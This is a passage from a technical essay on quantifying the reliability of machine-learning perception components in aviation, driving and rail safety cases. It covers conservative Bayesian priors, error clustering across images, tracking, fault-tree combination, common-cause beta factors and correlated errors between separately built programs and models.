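The results depend on what counts as a typical small change. Dong and colleagues assume that all alterations within a region are equally likely. When they trained the CIFAR-10 network to resist small alterations, its error in the ordinary test rose from 8.5% to 16.3%, yet its estimated error rate fell. The estimate is a better guide than the ordinary test only if images in service vary as the artificial alterations do. A camera on a moving aircraft produces blur and changes of light, which alter many pixels together. In their experiment with a wheeled robot that detects traffic signs, however, the same kind of training reduced the detection score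 from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they concluded that such a large drop can make the component less reliable overall.

### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it, such as how similar products performed or how carefully it was developed. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates, and updates it with the test results. However, nobody can justify a complete distribution, and at very low error rates its details can determine the answer.

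With conservative Bayesian inference, engineers need to state only a few beliefs. The method then finds the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with those beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, took an early step toward this method, starting with an expert who is uncertain about a single claim they have made.

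Suppose an engineer is confident, with probability a, that the error rate is no higher than a development target t. The engineer wants to claim a looser bound b and has seen n demands without a failure. The least favourable prior puts probability a on an error rate of exactly t, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the remaining probability just above b, where a bad component is most likely to have produced a clean record by luck. This gives

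worst-case confidence = a(1 − t)^n / [a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

For the sign detector, let b be the budget of 2 missed signs in 10,000 and t a tenth of that.

| Prior confidence that the target is met | Failure-free approaches needed for 95% confidence in the budget |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 75% | 10,300 |
| 90% | 4,150 |
| 94% | 1,070 |

An engineer who is already 95% confident in a claim before testing needs no tests to reach that level. The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior belief, so a reviewer should ask for as much evidence for that belief as for the test results.

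At very low rates, an engineer must start with an extreme belief, and it still saves only a limited amount of testing. An engineer who is already 90% sure that the rate is below one in 10 billion needs about 830 million failure-free demands to claim fewer than one failure in a billion demands. Direct testing requires about 3 billion, so the engineer still needs 28% of the testing. No test could have justified the starting belief. Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion about combined evidence therefore still holds.

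### How one failure changes the calculation

The stated beliefs matter even more once a failure occurs. Salako and Muhammad examine this for their self-driving car monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing an unsafe movement. Some logs record a failure but not which kind it was. An assessor might think it safe to count every failure alike.

In their illustration, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor's error rate is at most 1.09 in 10 billion decisions. As long as the monitor has not failed, the calculation gives the same answer whether or not it distinguishes the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that the monitor fails once after a failure-free record just long enough to give 95% confidence. For a record of about 900 billion decisions, the table shows how many more failure-free decisions would restore that confidence.

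| What the assessor uses | Further failure-free decisions needed |
|---|---|
| The number of failures only | about 10 billion |
| The kind of failure, and a belief that each kind has a probability of at least 10^-15 | about 10 trillion |
| The kind of failure, and a belief only that the total error rate is above some minimum | no number is enough |

Ignoring which kind of failure occurred makes the result more optimistic. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred has to accept that even a good monitor fails occasionally. If the assessor also knows that the failure was a needless intervention, however, a sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would fail only by missing real dangers. The needless intervention would then prove that the monitor is bad, and no later success would change that conclusion. Setting a minimum probability for each kind of failure rules out the most extreme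 version of this view.

That minimum is hard to justify, but its exact value matters less than whether it is above zero. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, lowering it a thousandfold, from 10^-15 to 10^-18, raises the 10 trillion by little more than half, but lowering it to zero makes recovery impossible. Salako and Muhammad support a minimum by citing pedestrian detectors that still made errors in large comparisons. Those error rates were far above 10^-15, so they are better evidence that detectors are imperfect than evidence for any particular minimum.

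Salako and Muhammad recommend that assessors with incomplete logs repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and take the lowest confidence, which still gives a cautious result. For two failures of unknown type, this means three calculations, assuming that zero, one or two of the failures were needless interventions.

Salako and Muhammad also test the assumption that decisions are independent, using a much looser bound of 1 error in 100. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. This happens because a car with a high average error rate can still have a long clean record if it spends a very long time in easy conditions. More miles on the same dry motorway can't remove this doubt. They stress that their targets are illustrative and that they have not linked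 errors per decision to accidents per mile.

### How a false assumption would show

Each approach replaces most of the missing test data with an assumption, and engineers can check those assumptions in different ways.

| Method | What it needs | Assumption that matters most | Sign that the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted search | A simulator and an operational profile | The simulator and the profile match reality, and the search has found every important failure region | Real flights, or randomly chosen simulator runs, fail where the fitted model predicts success |
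| Sum over cells | Labelled data that represent use, and a way to alter inputs realistically | The network is mostly right in cells without labels | An ordinary random test gives a higher error rate than the sum |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | A record of operation and a justified prior belief | The component probably meets a target stricter than the claim | A failure occurs much earlier than the target would suggest |

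Some of these checks need relatively few tests. Thirty thousand random simulator runs in the region where the model predicts no failures would show whether it misses failures in more than 1 in 10,000 runs there. A random test of a few thousand labelled images can expose a large error in a sum over cells. Conservative Bayesian inference has no such check in advance, but an early failure is strong evidence against the prior. If the error rate were 1.09 in 10 billion, the chance of a failure in the first million decisions would be about 1 in 9,000.

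At the lowest failure rates, the first failure may come too late to be a useful warning. Suppose engineers claim one failure per billion hours, and the true rate is a hundred times higher. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would operate for an average of 33 years before the first failure.

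## Turning errors on single inputs into failures per demand

The average error rate describes single inputs, but a safety target limits how often the whole function fails. The same average error rate can lead to very different failure rates, because errors tend to cluster. For example, the same glare, fog or odd paintwork can affect all 12 images from one approach to a "No Entry" sign.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that safety cases for automated driving usually do not connect single errors to system failures. In a template they describe, the sample claim for a whole car is at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the sample claim for a component is that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no argument connecting the detector's performance to the crash rate.

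### Three patterns with the same miss rate

The figures below are calculated examples, not measurements. In each pattern, the network misses the sign in 10% of images on average. The component fails on an approach if the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images.

| Pattern of misses | Failures per approach | Relative to the budget of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: every image has the same 10% chance of a miss | about 5 in 100,000 | a quarter |
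| Hard signs: the network misses 1% of signs in 90% of their images, and all other signs in 9.2% | about 1 in 100 | 50 times |
| All or nothing: the network misses 10% of signs in every image, and never misses the others | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

The calculation for the hard signs is

average miss rate = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.092 ≈ 0.1

failures per approach ≈ 0.01 × 0.9995 + 0.99 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.01

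The component fails on nearly every hard sign, and these signs account for almost all of its failures. On the other 99% of signs it performs slightly better than in the independent pattern.

A network that missed exactly seven images on some approaches and none on the rest would fail more often than an all-or-nothing network. Seven misses are enough for a failure, so it would fail on 0.1 × 12/7, or about 17%, of approaches. A network that never missed more than six images on an approach would never fail. An average miss rate of 0.1 is therefore compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 17%. To guarantee that the failure rate stays within the budget however the misses are distributed, the average miss rate would have to be below 0.0002 × 7/12, or about 1.2 in 10,000.

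Simulated driving shows a similar effect. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car follows another vehicle while its perception system sometimes fails to detect that vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection frequency up to about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more than the detection frequency. Even a car with a low detection frequency could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

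### Testing whole approaches

The most direct method is to test whole approaches and count those on which the component fails to confirm the sign. Supporting the budget requires about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. Correlation within an approach doesn't matter, because each approach counts as one case. Labelling is simple because an airport map shows where the signs are.

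The test still requires many approaches, and a good component can easily fail it. If misses were independent, so that the component failed on only 5 approaches in 100,000, it would have about a 47% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure.

Testing single images and measuring how their errors correlate seems to require far fewer approaches. An exact test of the miss rate needs about 6,500 independent images. In the hard-sign pattern, the correlation between misses on the same approach is about 0.07, so with 12 images per approach, the number of images must be multiplied by a design effect of 1 + 11 × 0.07 ≈ 1.8. About 1,000 approaches would then be enough, a fifteenth of the number needed for the direct test.

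The average and the correlation together still don't determine the failure rate. Suppose the network's miss rate is 18% for half of all signs and 2% for the other half. The average miss rate is again 0.1 and the correlation about 0.07, but the component fails on about one approach in 1,000, a tenth of the rate in the example with hard signs. The following table gives the expected results for 1,000 approaches.

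| Pattern of misses | Correlation | Approaches with five or six misses | Approaches with seven or more misses (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4.3 | 0.05 |
| Half the signs at 18%, half at 2% | 0.07 | 23 | 1 |
| 1% hard signs | 0.07 | 2.9 | 10 |

Testers can look for clustering by counting the misses on each approach. When difficulty varies gradually from sign to sign, many approaches come close to failing. Seeing 23 near-failures when only four would be expected if misses were independent would be a clear warning of clustering. Hard signs give no such warning, because the network typically misses 10 or 11 of their images.

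This matters most when hard signs are too rare to appear in the test. Suppose 3 signs in 10,000 are hard and misses on all other signs are independent. The component then fails on about 3.5 approaches in 10,000, well over the budget, although the average miss rate rises only from 0.1 to about 0.1002. A test of 1,000 approaches has a 74% chance of including no hard sign, and a correlation model fitted to the results would then not reveal the problem.

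A small test with a correlation model is therefore a good way to reject a bad design early. If 1% of signs were hard, 1,000 approaches would almost certainly reveal it. To accept the component, though, engineers need either the large test of whole approaches or some other reason to believe that no more than about 1.5 signs in 10,000 are hard. An airline with a few fixed destinations might be able to check every sign on its routes, but it would have to do so in different weather and light.

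### What tracking and filtering do to errors

The rule that requires six detections in 12 images is a simple way to combine outputs over time. Many systems use more elaborate methods, such as a tracker, which links detections from successive images into a "track" of one object, or a filter, which combines successive measurements to reduce noise.

Cima and colleagues describe both in their report for EASA and Daedalean, using the example of a camera system that detects other aircraft in flight. When the network detects something new, the tracker starts a tentative track and reports it only after confirming it. If the network later misses the aircraft in some images, the tracker can extrapolate the aircraft's position from its earlier movement. The tracker deletes the track when detections stop matching it.

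Such a tracker removes most isolated errors. One false detection doesn't produce a confirmed track, and one missed image doesn't make a confirmed track disappear. Persistent errors are a different matter. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the car in 10% of images independently, the probability of missing it in 14 given images in a row would be 10^-14. If instead each miss had a 90% chance of leading to another, with the same average miss rate, the probability would be

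0.1 × 0.9^13 ≈ 0.025

or about one in 40.

Tracking can also make a persistent error last longer. Once the tracker has deleted a real car, it has to confirm a new track when the network starts detecting the car again, so the car stays missing after the misses end. Similarly, if false detections last long enough to create a confirmed track, and the tracker deletes tracks only after nine misses, the non-existent object remains for another 0.9 seconds at ten images per second. Extrapolation is also risky, because an aircraft may turn while the network is missing it.

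Filters depend even more directly on how errors are related. Cima and colleagues explain that most filtering techniques assume that errors average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated over time. If a filter averages 12 position measurements with uncorrelated errors, the typical error of the average is 29% of that of a single measurement. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5, it is 74%. A filter designed for uncorrelated errors would still calculate 29%, so software that relied on its output would overestimate the position's precision by a factor of about two and a half.

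Cima and colleagues give two reasons why a network may be wrong on an image. The network may have an isolated weak point, where changing a single pixel could correct the answer, so an error on one image needn't make an error on the next more likely. Or the image may come from a region of the operating conditions that is hard to learn or had little training data, which produces "sequences of heightened errors". They recommend measuring average errors separately for parts of the operating conditions to find such regions. Developers can then improve the training data or deal with the weak regions in another way.

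Their design limits the network to single images and leaves everything that depends on time to conventional software, which is easier to analyse. This is sensible, but that software still needs correct information about how the network's errors cluster. The public version of the report omits the worked analysis of the tracker for confidentiality, so readers can't see how the company would calculate the rate of lost tracks.

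A related project gives some idea of what such an analysis has to include. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) studies a Daedalean system that guides small aircraft to a runway. During the first test flight, the system temporarily lost guidance on two approaches. The fault tree for this failure lists consecutive misses by the network, rather than single misses, as a possible cause. The paper also examines how long the network's errors stay correlated and how often the system loses its lock on the runway, neither of which an average error rate measures.

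### From failures per approach to failures per hour

The hourly failure rate is the probability of failure per demand times the number of demands per hour. Pai's aircraft has 0.5 demands per hour, and his budget of 0.0004 missed signs per flight is 0.0001 per hour. With independent misses, the component fails 0.000025 times per hour, which is within the budget. With 1% hard signs, it fails 0.005 times per hour, which is five times the target for the entire alert system, before counting any hardware failures.

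Multiplying the per-image miss rate by the number of images gives a meaningless result. At a miss rate of 0.1, a flight with two approaches of 12 images each has an average of 2.4 missed images, or 0.6 per hour. That is 6,000 times the budget for missed signs, yet the component comfortably meets that budget if misses are independent.

The hourly figure is also an average over all the places where the aircraft operate. If an airline's home airport has a hard sign that its aircraft pass on every four-hour flight, the alert fails there about once per flight, or 0.25 times per hour, which is 50 times the fleet average of 0.005. The fleet could meet its target even if one airline's alert almost never worked where it was needed.

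Some functions, such as detecting other aircraft, run continuously, and a fault matters when a demand arrives during it. For a detection system that advises a pilot, Cima and colleagues classify an unannounced loss of detection as major if there is no threat and as hazardous if there is one. Suppose, for illustration, that the system is silently unavailable 1% of the time, and that the aircraft meets another on a collision course once in 1,000 hours. If the two are independent, an encounter coincides with an outage once in 100,000 hours. If haze causes the outages and also makes collisions more likely, the rate is higher.

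False alerts occur when there is no sign, so they have no corresponding demand and need a separate rate. Testers can count them per flight or per hour of taxiing. They could use the recordings from 7,500 flights to count both false alerts and missed signs. If the recordings contained no false alerts, testers could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0004 per flight.

### Counting harmless errors separately

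If the network misses each image independently with probability 0.1, about 72% of approaches contain at least one missed image, but only 0.005% end in a failure. Nearly all the misses are therefore harmless, and counting them as failures in a safety calculation would lead assessors to reject a usable component.

Salay and colleagues formalize the difference with what they call a hazardous misperception pattern. It combines a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would lead to a crash in that scenario. For example, a car waiting to turn left may fail to detect an oncoming vehicle for long enough to start turning. Failing to detect a vehicle far away may have no consequences. They limit the safety claim to hazardous patterns and break each one down into how often the scenario occurs, how often the errors occur in it and how often a crash follows. Expressed as an hourly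 rate, this is

crashes per hour = scenarios per hour × P(error pattern in the scenario) × P(crash after the error pattern)

The second factor is the one the developers of the learned component can measure and improve, but its definition depends on how the whole car behaves.

The definition of a persistent error can be fairly simple. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of how hardware faults affect object detectors, counts an error as persistent if it appears in or near the same place in at least ten of 15 consecutive images. At 30 images per second, 15 images span half a second, which the paper estimates is the critical time for reacting to a persistent false object.

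Counting harmful and harmless errors together can lead developers to choose the wrong component. Suppose one detector misses 1,000 vehicles in a test, all far away, while another misses 500, including 50 within braking distance. The second detector is more dangerous, even though it makes half as many errors.

Developers should still record harmless errors, because a change elsewhere in the system can make them harmful. If the sign detector's designers raised the confirmation threshold from six detections to eight to reduce false alerts, approaches with five or six missed images would become failures. If misses were independent, the failure rate would rise from 5 in 100,000 to about 4 in 1,000 with the same network.

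## Combining the component's errors with other faults

Even with a perfect network, a sign alert fails if the camera or computer stops working. To check that the whole alert meets its safety target, engineers start with a measured or calculated probability for each cause of failure and work up the fault tree.

### Adding causes that are each sufficient

Rare causes that meet at an OR gate simply add up, provided that they are in the same unit. The learned component has a failure probability per approach to a sign, while the camera and the computer have failure rates per hour. If the camera can fail without anyone noticing, what matters is whether it is already dead when the aircraft reaches a sign:

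probability of a dead camera at a sign ≈ failure rate × average time since the last check

Suppose the camera fails silently once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test runs before every four-hour flight. The aircraft encounters one sign before take-off and one after landing, on average two hours after the self-test, so the probability that the camera has failed by the time it is needed is 0.00002. A computer that fails half as often adds 0.00001. The table combines these values with the learned component's failures, both for independent misses and for misses that cluster on a few hard signs.

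| Cause | Failures per approach, independent misses | Failures per approach, 1% hard signs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Computer | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Learned component | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.00008 | 0.01003 |

With independent misses, the learned component causes about 60% of the failures, and a camera that failed half as often would lower the total by about 12%. With hard signs, the learned component causes 99.7% of the failures, so better hardware would make no noticeable difference.

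The maintenance schedule can also change which term is largest. If the camera's self-test ran only once every 100 hours, the average time since the last check would be 50 hours and the camera's term would rise to 0.0005. If the network's misses were independent, the camera would then cause almost 90% of the failures, and engineers would reduce failures more by testing the camera often than by improving the network.

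Engineers also have to decide which part's failure rate should include each cause. Dirt on the lens, for example, can count as a camera fault or as a difficult image for the network. If the test images came from a camera that was sometimes dirty, the network's measured miss rate already includes the dirt, and adding it to the camera's rate would count it twice. If the testers cleaned the lens before every recording, the miss rate doesn't include the dirt, and the system's failure estimate will omit it unless the camera's rate includes it.

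### When the model needs an independent safeguard

Delseny and colleagues base the choice of design on how the model's error rate compares with the acceptable risk, so the choice for the same component depends on how much harm its errors do. If misses are independent, the sign detector fails 0.000025 times per hour. The table compares this rate with the FAA's limits, supposing that missing a sign has more serious effects than in Pai's example.

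| Effect of a missed sign | Limit per hour | Detector's rate | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10^-3 | 40 times below the limit | The existing development standards, since engineering faults are the larger risk |
| Major | 10^-5 | 2.5 times the limit | Model errors and engineering faults together within the limit |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 | 250 times the limit | A safeguard that is independent of the model |

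When the model's error rate is close to the acceptable risk, Delseny and colleagues allow the model to act without a separate filter on its output. The developers must still follow the engineering standards in full, including any protection the standards require against double or triple faults. For a failure with a major effect, the sign detector's error rate would have to fall by more than a factor of 2.5, because hardware failures also count toward the limit.

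For a hazardous effect, the safeguard has to catch at least 249 of every 250 signs that the detector misses. These signs are harder to detect than the average sign. A safeguard that finds 99.9% of all signs would still be inadequate if it found only 90% of the ones the detector misses.

Adding a safeguard such as a monitor also moves the strict engineering requirements onto the safeguard. Under the approach that Morikawa and Matsubara describe, developers build the monitor to the safety level that originally applied to the learned component. The learned component can then count as not safety-related, provided the developers have first found and removed any causes that could disable both and any ways a failure of one could make the other fail.

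Delseny and colleagues don't say how large a gap separates one case from the next. A detector with an error rate ten times the limit could reasonably fall under either case, but an independent safeguard is safer if the estimate is uncertain.

### What independence is worth

Two independent sign detectors that each miss 1 sign in 1,000 both miss the same sign once in a million approaches. If each has a miss rate of p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

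P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, this gives a joint-miss probability of about 0.0001. That is about 100 times the probability if the misses were independent, even though many people would call a correlation of 0.1 weak.

An ordinary test will often fail to reveal a correlation between two detectors' misses. If the correlation is 0.1, a test of 10,000 independent approaches would produce one joint miss on average, and none about 36% of the time. A test of this size with no joint misses therefore does not prove that the detectors' misses are independent.

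A more informative test measures how often the second detector misses signs that the first has missed. If the misses are independent, this rate is 1 in 1,000, but with a correlation of 0.1 it is about 1 in 10. Testers can rule out the higher rate at 95% confidence if the second detector catches all of 30 signs that the first missed, which takes about 30,000 approaches. Showing that the second detector misses only 1 in 1,000 of these signs requires about 3,000 misses by the first and 3 million approaches, as many as verifying a joint miss rate of one in a million directly.

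Reliability engineers usually calculate the effect of shared causes with the beta factor. Beta (β) is the share of one channel's failures that come from causes that disable every channel at once. For two channels with the same failure probability p,

P(both fail) = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Setting p = 0.001 gives the following results.

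| β | Probability that both fail | Improvement over a single channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 2 times |

When β is 0.01 or more, the shared causes produce nearly all the joint failures. A third channel then adds little protection, because in this model the shared causes disable it too. With β at 0.1, going from two channels to three lowers the probability of a total failure by less than 1%, while reducing β lowers it much more.

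For hardware, engineers often choose β by using checklists to assess how well separated and how different the channels are. For learned components, Delseny and colleagues list five ways to make channels differ. Channels can use different training data, which helps against corrupted examples, or different kinds of model, which helps against the weaknesses of any one kind. They can also use different software frameworks, sensors or processors, which protects against faults in any one of them. Two networks trained on different images but connected to the same camera would still fail together when the lens is dirty.

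Adding channels can also increase false alerts. If either detector can trigger the alert, their false-alert rates add up, even though multiplying their miss rates gives a lower overall miss rate. Requiring both to agree reduces false alerts but increases misses.

### Programs written separately still failed together

Software engineers had hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this idea statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random test cases.

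They then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. A version failed if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. Given the individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 cases in which two or more versions failed.

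The effect was much stronger for some pairs than for others. One Virginia version failed 71 times, and two California versions failed in the same 71 cases. A majority vote among these three on the complete output would have been wrong at least 71 times, no better than the Virginia version alone. If the three had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong less than once in a million cases. The two versions in another pair failed 1,149 and 9,656 times, including 15 times together, close to the 11 expected if they failed independently.

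Some of the shared faults arose because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding makes this fail in borderline cases. More than one forgot that the angle between three points on a straight line can be either zero or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for these mistakes.

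Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that independence did not hold for this program. They said that the result might not extend to other programs and that separately written versions could still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work by Hatton found useful gains even without independence. The experiment is therefore evidence against multiplying the failure rates of separate versions, but not against using more than one version.

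Expert judgement cannot establish that failures are independent at very low failure rates either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli found the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

### Trained models also share errors

Separately trained networks may have even more in common than separately written programs, because they often learn from similar data. Recent measurements come mainly from language models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked up to 15 models to make rough estimates of quantities. Across four sets of questions, the errors of two different models had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.60, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Using a different model therefore reduced the shared error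 but was far from eliminating it. Mistakes in the answer key explained only a small part of the shared error.

The correlations are between the sizes of numerical errors, so they don't apply directly to a detector that either finds a sign or misses it, but they show that 0.1 is not an especially pessimistic assumption. If two detectors that each miss 1 sign in 1,000 had a correlation of 0.37, they would both miss about 1 sign in 2,700, so adding the second detector would reduce misses by a factor of less than three.

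*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. On multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. If 15 models with independent errors were each right 80% of the time, their majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time.

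When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A system that compares two channels and stops if they disagree, as the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 do, cannot detect an error when both channels give the same wrong answer.

Choosing models from different developers may reduce shared errors, although the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often when both were wrong. The estimation study found no clear difference between related and unrelated models. The 2025 paper also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Improving both channels could therefore make each one fail less often but raise β, which would reduce the benefit of having two.

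In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) propose measuring how much object detectors' errors overlap by counting the objects that at least one detector gets right and the objects that all of them get right. Suppose an image contains a person whom both detectors find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. Two-thirds of the objects are found by at least one detector, and one-third by both. Any method of combining the two detectors will score between these limits, and no voting rule can find the dog. Developers can therefore see how much a second detector could contribute before they choose a voting rule.

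### A driverless freight train with six channels

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) carry out a complete calculation of this kind for freight trains that have no staff on board, travel at up to 120 kilometres per hour and use only cameras to detect obstacles. The tolerable rate of missed obstacles is one per 10 million hours, which is less strict than for a passenger train because a collision endangers fewer people.

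Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras and processors. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel finds one. The train carries three such modules, and a further voter applies the brakes unless all three report that the track is clear. The train therefore hits an undetected obstacle only if all six channels miss it or a voter fails.

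#### Testing for kinds of obstacle that the network never sees

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for finding systematic gaps in the network, based on the coupon collector's problem. A collector who buys random packets, each containing one of ten equally common coupons, needs about 29 packets on average to complete the set. In the test, each coupon is a group of images that the network recognizes as obstacles. Moving gradually from one image to another within a group never changes the network's answer. The testers draw random obstacle images until they have drawn at least one from every group.

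They then suppose that there is another kind of obstacle, which appears with some small probability and which the network always misses. They calculate how many images they would have to draw to encounter this kind as well as all the known groups, and continue drawing until they reach that number. If they find no obstacle outside the known groups, they conclude with the chosen confidence that no such kind exists.

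Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this test to counting errors in a random sample, which takes too many images when errors are rare. But the new test has the same problem. The network misses any obstacle image outside every known group, so the testers are still looking for a first error. If the unseen kind makes up 1 in 10,000 obstacles, they need about 30,000 images for a 95% chance of drawing at least one example, the same number as in an ordinary error-free test. Finding the groups inside a large network adds further work.

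#### Testing whether the channels are independent

The study also tests whether the two channels of a module process images in a similar way. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test, a standard check for association between two variables, then checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically linked. If they are, the developers retrain or redesign the network; otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues treat the channels' misses as independent.

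That last step is hard to accept. Two channels that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their explanations should be related even if their misses are not. Two channels could also examine quite different pixels and both miss a grey object on grey gravel. Finding no statistical link is weak evidence when the test is unlikely to detect one.

At the error rates in the study, it would be easy to test directly whether the channels fail independently. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, both would miss about 16 of 10,000 if their errors were independent, and about 54 if the errors had a correlation of 0.1. Testers could tell these cases apart by counting the obstacles that both channels miss.

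#### The claimed hazard rate

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, since published results suggest that neither technology can currently get below 2%. They model the module as a Markov chain, which describes how it moves between states such as "camera working" and "obstacle missed", and calculate the probability of each outcome. A module misses 0.16% of obstacles (0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016). Faults in the sensors and voters hardly affect this result.

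They also assume that the train meets an obstacle or a badly degraded image twice a day. This gives

single module: (2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10^-4 missed obstacles per hour

three modules: (2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10^-10 missed obstacles per hour

The paper's figure of 6 × 10^-5 for the single module appears to be a slip, but its figure for three modules is correct. The three-module figure is almost 300 times lower than the limit, and Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system could be certified today.

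Nearly all of this margin comes from assuming that the misses are independent, which in effect lets the calculation multiply six miss rates of 0.04. Whether the design passes depends very little on how good the detectors are. Even if each channel missed one obstacle in ten, the result would be 8.3 × 10^-8 per hour, still just within the limit.

The combined miss rate depends heavily on which causes of error the modules share. Suppose a share β of each module's misses comes from causes that affect all three modules. These causes alone produce β × 1.3 × 10^-4 missed obstacles per hour, so to stay within the limit β can be at most about 0.00075, or 1 shared miss in 1,300. With a β of 1%, which would be good for separate pieces of hardware, the rate is 13 times the limit. In terms of obstacles, the limit allows all six channels to miss the same one at most about once in 800,000. Verifying this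 directly would take about 2.5 million obstacles, or 3,400 years on one train that meets two a day.

Gleirscher and colleagues consider bad weather, which they call the one common cause that the design cannot avoid. They expect at least one camera to detect that fog, snow or a sandstorm has ruined its image, after which the train stops. The result therefore also requires that a camera always detects weather bad enough to hide an obstacle. Light mist, low sun or an unusual object could hide an obstacle without any camera detecting a problem.

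The railway standard accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults but does not cover the errors of a trained network. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products. They also suggest adding radar or laser sensors to reduce the hazard rate further, which would protect better against failures with a shared cause than a fourth camera module would.

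The calculation covers only missed obstacles. Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so their rates of false detection add together. If each channel wrongly reported an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about once a week.

### Carrying uncertainty up the tree

Every number in a fault tree comes from limited evidence, yet the total often appears as a single figure. As far as Delseny and colleagues know, classical safety assessment does not quantify how accurate its results are. Instead, engineers build in some pessimism, restrict the analysis to foreseeable conditions, compare several kinds of analysis and revise the assessment after accidents.

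Once the component's error rate has been measured, the simplest way to bound the system's total failure rate is to add the upper confidence bounds on the failure rate from each cause. By the union bound, three 95% bounds guarantee only 85% confidence in the total, so engineers who want 95% can calculate each bound at about 98.3%.

The table applies this to the sign alert, using invented test records for the three parts. As before, the average time between the self-test and a sign is two hours.

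| Cause | Test record | 95% bound per approach | 98.3% bound per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2 failures in 200,000 hours | 0.00006 | 0.00008 |
| Computer | 1 failure in 200,000 hours | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |
| Learned component | No failures in 15,000 approaches | 0.00020 | 0.00027 |
| Total | | 0.00031 | 0.00041 |

The guaranteed total of 0.00041 is pessimistic, because all three estimates are unlikely to be much too low at once. A simulation gives a less cautious figure by drawing a failure rate for each part, weighted by how plausible the test record makes it, adding the three rates, and repeating this many thousands of times. If we assume that every rate was equally plausible before the tests, 95% of the totals fall below about 0.00025. Unlike the guaranteed total, this figure depends on that assumption.

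Simulation also shows where more evidence would help. Most of the spread here comes from the learned component, so testing it on more approaches would reduce the total spread more than extra hours of hardware testing would.

When two identical cameras feed an AND gate and share one estimated failure rate, each run of the simulation must use the same drawn rate for both, because an estimate that is too low for one is too low for the other. If nobody has yet seen a failure and all rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, using the same draw doubles the average probability that both fail, compared with drawing the rates separately. Uncertainty about β, the fraction of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel through a shared cause, usually matters more. For two channels that each miss 1 in 1,000, a β between 0.01 and 0.1 gives a joint miss rate between 1 in 91,000 and 1 in 10,000.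 Measuring each channel's miss rate more precisely would barely narrow this range.

### Updating the estimate while the system runs

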